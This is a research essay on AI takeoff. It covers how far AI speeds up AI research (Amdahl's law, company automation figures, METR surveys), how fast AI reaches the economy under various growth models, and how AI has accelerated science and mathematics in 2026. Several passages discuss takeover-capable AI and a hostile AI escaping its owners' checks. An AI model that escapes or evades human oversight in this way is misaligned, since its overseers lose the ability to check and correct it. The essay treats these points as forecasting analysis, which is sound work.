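### The share of work and the speed of the whole

Companies mostly report how much of their research AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project consists of five tasks that take a week each. AI learns to do four of them instantly, but the fifth still takes a week. The project now takes one week instead of five, so automating 80% of the work gives at most a fivefold speed-up. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

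The speed-up is smaller if AI creates more work for people. If the fifth task is checking the results, and AI produces so much that checking takes two weeks, the project is only 2.5 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks also adds far more speed than automating the earlier ones. Going from 80% to 95% automation raises the maximum speed-up from five times to 20 times, and reaching 99% raises it to 100 times. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest speed-up, then a much larger one when AI learns to do the rest.

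Anthropic has already described a textbook case of Amdahl's law, in which human code review had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research almost certainly did not go eight times as fast.

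### What developers and METR have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot easily check them. If Claude did that 26% in no time and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or lower, because people still have to supervise. Anthropic has also said that it finds no sustained twofold acceleration, which is more direct evidence about the speed of research than the index is.

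OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An OpenAI chart in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* shows every category of research activity rising since the start of the year. OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays, which, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, measures how much work the company hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

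These reports fit disagreement 4 well. AI is improving AI by taking on pieces of ordinary research, while people still choose the direction. The reports do not show how quickly AI will take on the rest.

METR has studied the speed-up more directly, and its 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to two times as productive. Anthropic's own researchers estimated a roughly fourfold gain in the document that accompanied the Claude Mythos Preview model in April. The increase since the 2025 trial is probably real, because early 2025 tools were much weaker, but people who report their own productivity are guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

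Epoch's index provides an outside check. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. It has risen by about that much each year since 2024, so effective compute has apparently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson's slides show the same growth rate for the decade before 2023. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the index should have started rising faster.

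### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI research has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. They start from the estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to Epoch's index. They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

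The actual figure, 9% per point, comes from spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% exceeds it. But the 9% is too high, because it treats researchers' productivity as if it were the whole research effort. By one estimate, researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, and most of the rest goes on computing. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises the total by only about 60%, or 3% per point, which is below even the 7% threshold.

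So AI research was probably not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026. But an average over 16 points may not reflect a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure before any correction would be 19% per point. The inputs are also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is strengthening and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

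### From doubled research to AI far beyond it

This part of the gap starts when AI has doubled the pace of AI research and kept it there. In Christiano's series, that happens after the first 12 months, and all the remaining doublings together take 12 more. Davidson's simulations give a somewhat longer period. The median time for software to double in efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation, the point at which AI can do all cognitive work, is five years away. It falls to 1.2 years when full automation is two years away and 0.2 years when it is one year away. The pace therefore doubles about two years before full automation. Davidson expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, to follow full automation in less than a year.

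The returns to research give a third estimate. Suppose that at the doubled pace, software first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take a little under three years. These three methods share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, one to three years seems a reasonable central range, with about two years most likely.

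The interval could be much longer if experiments or chips slow research. People could also lengthen it deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The interval could be shorter than a year if somebody finds a much better approach, as Kosoy imagined. Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a leap near the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. A takeover might also not require full automation, in which case the gap would end before this interval does.

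Forecasts of when AI research will begin to speed itself up vary widely. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people still set the direction.

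The start will also be hard to recognise. A company needs several months of results to tell a lasting doubling from one good model, and outsiders will usually learn of it later. If most people take a year to find out, half of a two-year interval will have passed by then.

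## Estimating how quickly AI ability reaches the economy

A developer can use a better model for its own research as soon as training ends, but a hospital or a building firm first has to hear about the model, buy it, get permission to use it and reorganise its work. If AI goes from doubling the pace of AI research to far surpassing people in about two years, the rest of the economy may have little time to respond. How much it responds depends on how long these steps take (the deployment lag) and on how much essential work still needs people.

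### Permits and reluctance

Yudkowsky argues that most of the delay in deploying AI comes from slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries", and has little to do with how good the AI is (Yudkowsky and Christiano). For example, flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but most barriers to trade and migration would remain because they aren't language barriers. Similarly, an AI that can drive a car will not get it onto the road if officials remain opposed and the AI can't change their minds.

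On this view, AI can produce large gains quickly only if it persuades officials or ignores them. Yudkowsky advises against building an AI that can persuade them, because he considers manipulating people the most dangerous skill to give a system that its developers hope to control. An AI that ignores officials is already out of human control, so he expects no break in the trend until the end.

The forum post *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarises a related argument by Dourado, an economist, about four large industries. He argues that land-use rules hold back housing and that regulation holds back energy and transport. In medicine, he thinks the largest gain would come from getting drugs to market more cheaply, but he blames most of the cost on dysfunction in the industry. Computers, the internet and smartphones removed none of these obstacles, and US productivity has grown slowly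 for most of the time since they appeared. Dourado does expect AI to transform the media, which he estimates at only about 2% of world output.

He also recalls watching a video over a dial-up connection as a teenager, at about one frame per second, and concluding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to say that online video would not contribute meaningfully to economic growth. The post's author found all this persuasive and became more open to Yudkowsky's order of events.

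*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of whether AI could raise world growth to 30% a year, makes the opposing case. It argues that regulation is unlikely to prevent such growth, because AI that could replace most workers would be worth far more than any recent invention and would bring military advantages. To prevent it, governments would have to cooperate for decades while the cost of training such AI kept falling. Britain tried something similar when it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, until the government gave up.

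This is a good argument that regulation cannot hold back growth indefinitely. But Yudkowsky's view only requires regulation to hold it back for the few years between useful AI and dangerous AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects. Even if they are right that AI will transform the economy this century, dangerous AI could still come first, as Yudkowsky argues.

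### Growth in the places that allow it

Christiano answers that some governments will probably let people build new factories and power lines even if others refuse. He adds that wide adoption need not involve many people, because a few large technology companies could account for much of it.

The effect of this on world output depends on the size of the economies that allow it. If output grows by 30% a year where AI is free to operate and by 3% everywhere else, and the permissive places make up 5% of the world economy, world output grows by only 4.4%. Their share has to reach about 26%, roughly that of the United States at market prices, before world growth reaches 10%. Starting from 5%, that would take about eight years. Christiano's reply is therefore much stronger if a very large economy is among the permissive ones.

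His other reply is that the deployment lag will shrink as AI improves. He says current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and the AI in between will fall somewhere in the middle. This is plausible because a weak tool may require a firm to redesign its work, whereas an AI that could do a whole office job might fit in much as a new employee does.

But a shrinking lag doesn't guarantee that intermediate systems affect the economy first. Suppose a 2027 model would take eight years to spread through the economy, a 2029 model four years, and a 2031 model one year. They would be in wide use in 2035, 2033 and 2032, so the strongest would spread first. Christiano's argument requires intermediate AI to spread faster than developers can replace it. Firms can help by building systems that let them swap in a newer model, so the time spent adopting the first one isn't wasted.

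### AI as a substitute for workers

Growth can be abrupt even without regulation or reluctance. Suppose again that AI and people do the same kinds of work and total output is the sum of the two. Human output stays at 1, and AI output, *a*, grows by a factor of *g* every year. The total is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year later. It doubles within the year if 1 + *ga* is at least 2(1 + *a*), which requires *a* to be at least 1/(*g* − 2). If *g* is 2 or less, the total never doubles within a year.

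The table applies this to Christiano's doubling test. The last column gives the time from the start of the first year in which AI raises total output by 10% to the start of the first year in which output doubles.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the total over the four years before | Years of warning after growth reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
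| 2.5-fold | 2 | 185% | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 98% | 2.7 |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 5-fold | 0.33 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 0.125 | 12% | 1.0 |

If human output grows by 3% a year, the world passes the test as long as AI output grows by less than about 3.2-fold a year, so threefold growth is almost exactly on the boundary. At tenfold growth the world clearly fails, because total output has risen by only an eighth when the one-year doubling begins. It fails even though AI output grows by the same factor every year and never jumps.

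Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* that proposed this model, said that AI's economic output was then more than tripling each year. He had raised his probability of failing the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that on worlds close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to sudden leaps of the kind Yudkowsky's colleagues describe.

He expected the real economy to change more slowly than in the model, for several reasons. AI and people would be better at different work, so together they would produce more than the sum of their separate outputs. For example, AI might handle short tasks while people handled long ones, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this difference alone would ensure a slow takeoff. Chips and factories would also multiply more slowly than software, and investment could not keep growing at its recent rate once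 it reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

But he also saw ways the change could be faster. Only a small share of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, research would speed up noticeably once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it was doing the work of billions. This feedback could then raise *g* while AI was still a small part of the economy.

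Hardware sets another limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could simulate at most perhaps 100 million workers, a few per cent of the human workforce. So even if somebody had written software as good as a human worker that year, output could not have doubled until manufacturers had made far more chips.

They also calculated how quickly an economy could grow by building more AI workers. If the hardware and electricity for one worker cost $15,000, an economy that invested about a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate for a rich country, could grow by 30% a year even without better technology. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. If the true amount is ten times larger, each worker would cost $150,000, and they think such growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. They left out the cost of robots.

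### When essential tasks stay human

AI does not yet do all the work that people do, and most products require many tasks that depend on one another. Economists call two tasks complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free recipes still needs cooks. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions and infinite when one task can fully replace another. If σ is below 1, production requires some of every task.

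The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". In their model, output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a weighted sum of each task's output raised to the same power. That power is negative when σ is below 1, so a task's term in the sum approaches zero as its output grows without limit. If AI makes output unlimited for tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, this factor is 1/(1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's law.

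Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that software makes up about 2% of US output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI became infinitely productive at a third of all the economy's work, which is equivalent to about half of what people are now paid to do.

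This leaves out what the replaced workers do next. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same model but assume that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − *s*). The table compares the two assumptions.

| Share of work AI does without limit | σ | Output if freed workers and equipment stay idle | Output if they all move to other tasks |
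|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| One third | 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

At a σ of 0.3, output would rise by 19% to 78% if AI could do a third of all work without limit. Spread over ten years, that adds between 1.8 and 6 percentage points to annual growth. For output to double in four years, AI would have to take over the whole third in that time, all the displaced workers would have to find equally useful work at once, and the usual 3% growth would have to continue. Retraining takes time, so a four-year doubling looks unachievable if AI automates only a third of the economy and tasks are as complementary as Jones and Tonetti think.

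Nobody knows σ for AI, however, and the answer depends heavily on it. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate of 0.4–0.5 for machines and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range from 0.45 to 0.87, and near the top of that range even partial automation would produce explosive growth. Both estimates describe how past machines replaced labour, and AI might replace it much more easily.

History gives some support to the weak-link view. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones observes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who work there are not 100 million times more productive. Someone told in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted an unrecognisable economy, but US growth continued at about 2% a year.

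Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to combine these economic limits with the growth of AI. The first part of the model turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, the combined measure of hardware and algorithms that Davidson used. In the second part, the computing power available for training and running AI determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers there are. The last part calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Essential tasks that still need humans, energy shortages and the cost of expanding factories quickly can slow growth.

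*GATE* also considers only two extremes, in which displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining jobs or leave the workforce for good. The difference between the last two columns of the table shows how much the choice between them can matter.

But *GATE* can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky. It assumes that a single benevolent planner decides how much the whole economy invests, and in its basic version the planner knows how AI will develop. This excludes delays from refused permits or from managers who wait for a competitor to try AI first. An optional setting adds uncertainty about AI, which probably reduces investment, but the model still leaves out much of the deployment lag that Yudkowsky expects. It may also underestimate AI's effect, because it omits technical progress outside AI and so doesn't count what AI might add to other research.

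### Why growth comes late

If tasks are complements, each one that AI takes over is worth more than the last, because fewer bottlenecks remain. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that steady automation would therefore produce slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. The table shows this for a σ of 0.5, assuming that AI can do its share of tasks in unlimited quantity and that the workers it replaces move immediately to the remaining tasks. Output is then proportional to 1/(1 − *x*)², where *x* is the share of tasks that AI does.

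| Share of tasks AI already does | Growth over the next year if the share rises by 1 point | If it rises by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 23% |
| 80% | 11% | 78% |
| 90% | 23% | 300% |
| 95% | 56% | No limit |

If AI's share of tasks rises by one percentage point a year, AI does half of all tasks before growth reaches 5%. This path still passes Christiano's test easily. Output first doubles within a year when the share goes from 97% to 98%, and by then it has already more than quintupled in four years. The order of events depends on where on the path a takeover-capable system appears. If it appears when AI does 95% of tasks, the economy has already been transformed, but at 50% an ordinary observer may have seen nothing unusual in the growth figures.

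Jones and Tonetti simulate a version of this process in which automation also speeds up research, which allows more automation. They estimate that machines in US business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If that continues, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, and growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030, and becomes infinite around 2060.

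In the slower version of their model, Jones and Tonetti compare a case where AI eventually does every task with one where people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth ultimately explodes in the first case and fades in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth figures from that period could not be used to tell which case applies.

The study is marked as preliminary, and its estimates of past automation are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks businesses had automated at different times, a method they call "heroic". When they halve its answers, the advantage of machines over workers in US business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to as little as 0.1. Their finding that businesses gained mostly by moving machines into new tasks is more robust. In most of their variants, halting this movement in 1950 would have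 eliminated well over half of later US productivity growth.

Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario is also slower than many AI researchers expect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, assumes earlier automation and forecasts growth of at least 30%, compared with the 13% that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches by 2040. This objection is as much about when automation happens as about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from historical rates of improvement, and even the computer industry's rate may be too slow if AI research accelerates as Davidson's model suggests.

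Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth is possible, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth of 30% a year this century at about even. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that people have built on less than 2% of habitable land. The speed of building factories would limit growth sooner. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%, so 30% would be twice its fastest rate.

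They also think AI's unreliability could plausibly prevent explosive growth if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and tasks were strongly complementary. With their formula and a σ of one third, AI would multiply output by eight in total, a huge gain that could still arrive slowly. This limit works against growth much more than against a takeover, because owners who distrust an AI will slow it down by checking its work, but a hostile AI that escaped their control would avoid those checks.

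### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise growth through investment and through use, and output figures include both. Spending on chips, buildings and power lines counts as output as soon as people produce them, whether or not the AI that runs on them turns out to be useful. The gains from using AI appear only when it helps people produce more or better goods and services.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose spending on data centres in a $30 trillion economy goes from $300 billion to $600 billion in one year. That adds one percentage point to growth, or half a point if half the spending goes on imported equipment, because GDP counts only domestic production. If spending stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. A building boom can therefore make an economy look transformed for a year or two, but growth would then slow even if the data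 centres remained fully used.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that spending on this scale could raise world output by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he expected bureaucracy to prevent much other growth. An increase of that size is well under 1% of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion. Growth from construction alone is consistent with both men's views, so growth from using AI would be much better evidence for Christiano, who expects AI's value to rise gradually in many industries.

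So far that evidence is weak. The US AI sector's $250 billion in 2025 was around a quarter of one per cent of world output, and CSIS did not find the largest productivity gains in the industries that use AI most. Jones and Tonetti's model and Yudkowsky's argument about permits would both predict small gains at this stage. The figures are also compatible with Christiano's view, because almost any exponential process looks negligible at a quarter of one per cent.

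Prices better indicate whether AI is substituting for workers in general. Quality-adjusted US production of AI grew more than twentyfold a year in 2024 and 2025, yet prices fell so fast that revenue grew only moderately. In the substitution model, a unit of AI work is always worth as much as the human work it matches. Competition between developers could explain part of the fall in prices, since customers would keep the gains. But we would also expect prices to fall if most of the additional AI work is worth little until people or other systems can use it.

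The substitution model's *g* is thus very uncertain. The quality-adjusted figure implies a sudden explosion, while revenue implies a much slower rise. The reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* proposed watching how large AI revenue becomes before AI is transformative. According to the reply, a slow takeoff would be very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how people valued speculative investments in AI.

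### How much growth there is time for

World output would grow by 10% in a year once AI was producing about 5% as much as people, or roughly $5 trillion, and its output was tripling annually. If AI's output tripled every year from $250 billion in 2025, it would reach that level in about 2028. If it only doubled every year, it would have to reach about $11 trillion to add as much growth, which would happen in 2030 or 2031. These dates are optimistic because the calculation counts every dollar of AI sales as an addition to what people produce and leaves out all the bottlenecks above.

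A four-year doubling of world output needs much more time. If AI far beyond human ability arrives about two years after AI doubles the pace of AI research, the four-year doubling would have to begin at least two years before research reached double pace to finish first. World growth would have to average 19% a year over those four years. In 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own research, and world growth was still near 3%. For output to double first, AI research would have to accelerate much more slowly than the central estimate while AI spread through the economy unusually fast. A shortage of chips could slow the research, but it would also limit how many AI workers businesses could run.

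So world output seems unlikely to complete a four-year doubling before the first takeover-capable system arrives. A single year of 10% growth before then is much more plausible, but still probably less likely than not unless *g* rises or dangerous AI takes longer than expected. Growth a percentage point or two above trend could easily come first, although construction might account for most of it. Measured by world output, the gap is more likely to be negative than positive, even if AI improves as steadily as Christiano expects.

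Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging one essential link can disable a whole system. His example is a person who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI has to improve nearly every essential task to raise output greatly, but an attacker can choose the easiest one to disrupt.

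An AI could, however, do serious damage without taking permanent control. A self-sufficient AI of the kind Cotra and Lee debate would face many of the bottlenecks that hold back growth, and economic output might well rise before anyone could build one. An AI that relied on human workers would need far less of the economy to be automated first.

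## Estimating how quickly AI ability speeds up science

Christiano claimed in 2022 that AI would have "radically advanced" human research and development. That claim is not about incomes, so science could meet his description even if world output stayed on trend.

### What would count as a radical advance

Four things might count: more papers, more important results, a shorter time from question to answer, or new technology in use.

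Papers are the easiest scientific output to count. In a study of 41.3 million natural science papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. The figures also describe individual scientists, and if AI users gain citations at their colleagues' expense, that gain does not speed up science as a whole. Hao's team also found that AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics.

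Counting important results is better, but somebody has to decide which results are important and new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that contained solutions. The mathematician who runs the list of Erdős's problems had marked them "open" because he did not know of a solution.

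The time AI takes to answer a scientific question depends on whether one counts the time people need to check and understand the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and verify the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the checked version probably solves the problem, but mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument at the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

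New technology comes into use too late to be much help in forecasting. If AI had doubled the pace of early drug research in 2024, most of the extra medicines would reach patients in the 2030s. The most useful measure is therefore important results that other people have checked, although these cover research but not development.

### How much of the work happens in a laboratory

Mathematicians and programmers need little equipment beyond a computer, and a programmer can test most code in seconds. In computational biology and materials science, a program can quickly predict a result, but somebody still has to make the protein or crystal to test it. Drug development and much of engineering are slower still, because patients take months to respond and prototypes take months to build.

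Christiano expects early transformative AI to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that initially involve many people (disagreement 15 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*). If so, AI should improve soonest in the fields where results come fastest. Those fields also have the least laboratory work to slow it down, so AI should speed up some sciences much more than others.

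AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky's example of a good tool with little effect on the wider world, belongs in the middle of this range. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in fifty years. US regulators went on approving roughly 50 new drugs a year. AlphaFold may still raise that number, since a drug usually takes ten years or more to develop. But chemists can learn little from a protein's shape about whether a drug will be safe and effective in patients.

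Materials science has the same problem. In 2023 DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, of which other researchers had independently made 736.

Yudkowsky's other example was vaccine design, where he blamed the delay on "bureaucratic time rather than technology time" (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. The table shows what happened next.

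| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Further analysis and US emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of almost a year. Yudkowsky is right about that, but only part of the delay was "bureaucratic". The main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and the researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease. They could have saved time by infecting volunteers deliberately, though whether to allow that is a question of ethics and regulation. Even then, they would have had to manufacture doses and wait for people's immune systems to respond.

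AI could also produce more medicines without making any of them arrive sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI picked better candidates and two in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. Christiano could fairly call that a radical advance even if each trial took as long as before, but the gain would take years to appear.

Better instructions might speed up the laboratory work itself. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not significant. Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.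 It is also weak evidence about experienced scientists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The *New York Times* reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude was used near the end of a long human project, and nobody has shown how much time it saved.

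### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has changed much faster. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company tried an internal model in February 2026 on ten research-level problems that experts had set as a challenge. By August the company had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for which the model generated the arguments and employees helped prepare the manuscripts. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems.

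*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the October release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. One paper from the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had been unable to rule out. The full Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line.

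The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. The model made nearly eleven attempts for each result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Even the higher figure is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. However, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems from one prompt as unverified until outsiders can test the model.

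Checking is well behind. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the share was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some to contain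 errors that might be serious.

By then there were more important results to argue about. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code and that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it a day later. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that it is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the central unsolved problem of computer science (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

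One way to measure the change is to count how many of the Millennium Prize problems have been solved. These are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026. Between September and November, AI companies or their employees claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and part of the problem on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics.

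The Yang–Mills claim is the weakest of these. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists accepted that OpenAI's model had proved the theory exists mathematically. The physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless further results accompany it. But the Riemann hypothesis alone would be an extraordinary result for one autumn.

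Mathematics and theoretical computer science have therefore sped up a lot, as measured by the number of important results. This would remain true even if reviewers rejected many of the October manuscripts. In July 2025 the best systems failed the sixth problem of a contest for school students, and only sixteen months later an AI had supplied crucial steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence for programming is much weaker, since it is mostly workers' guesses about their own productivity. No comparable measurement shows biology, materials science or medicine speeding up as a whole.

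### Correct, understood and useful

Christiano argues in disagreement 19 that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". If so, human experts could keep up with AI scientists by reviewing their work. Mathematics ought to be the best case for this, since a computer can check the proofs.

Lean makes one kind of checking easy, but it can only confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the five physicists took about two weeks to check that a million lines of code for the Yang–Mills proof corresponded to the right problem, and they "do not claim to fully understand"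 the accompanying 1,147 pages.

Understanding the results takes even longer. One of the October papers claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career. Her husband reports in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Alpöge did not publish a written version of his own proof because the machine-generated draft was more than 250,000 pages long. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of the 372 October results, understanding them all would take 31 years of human work.

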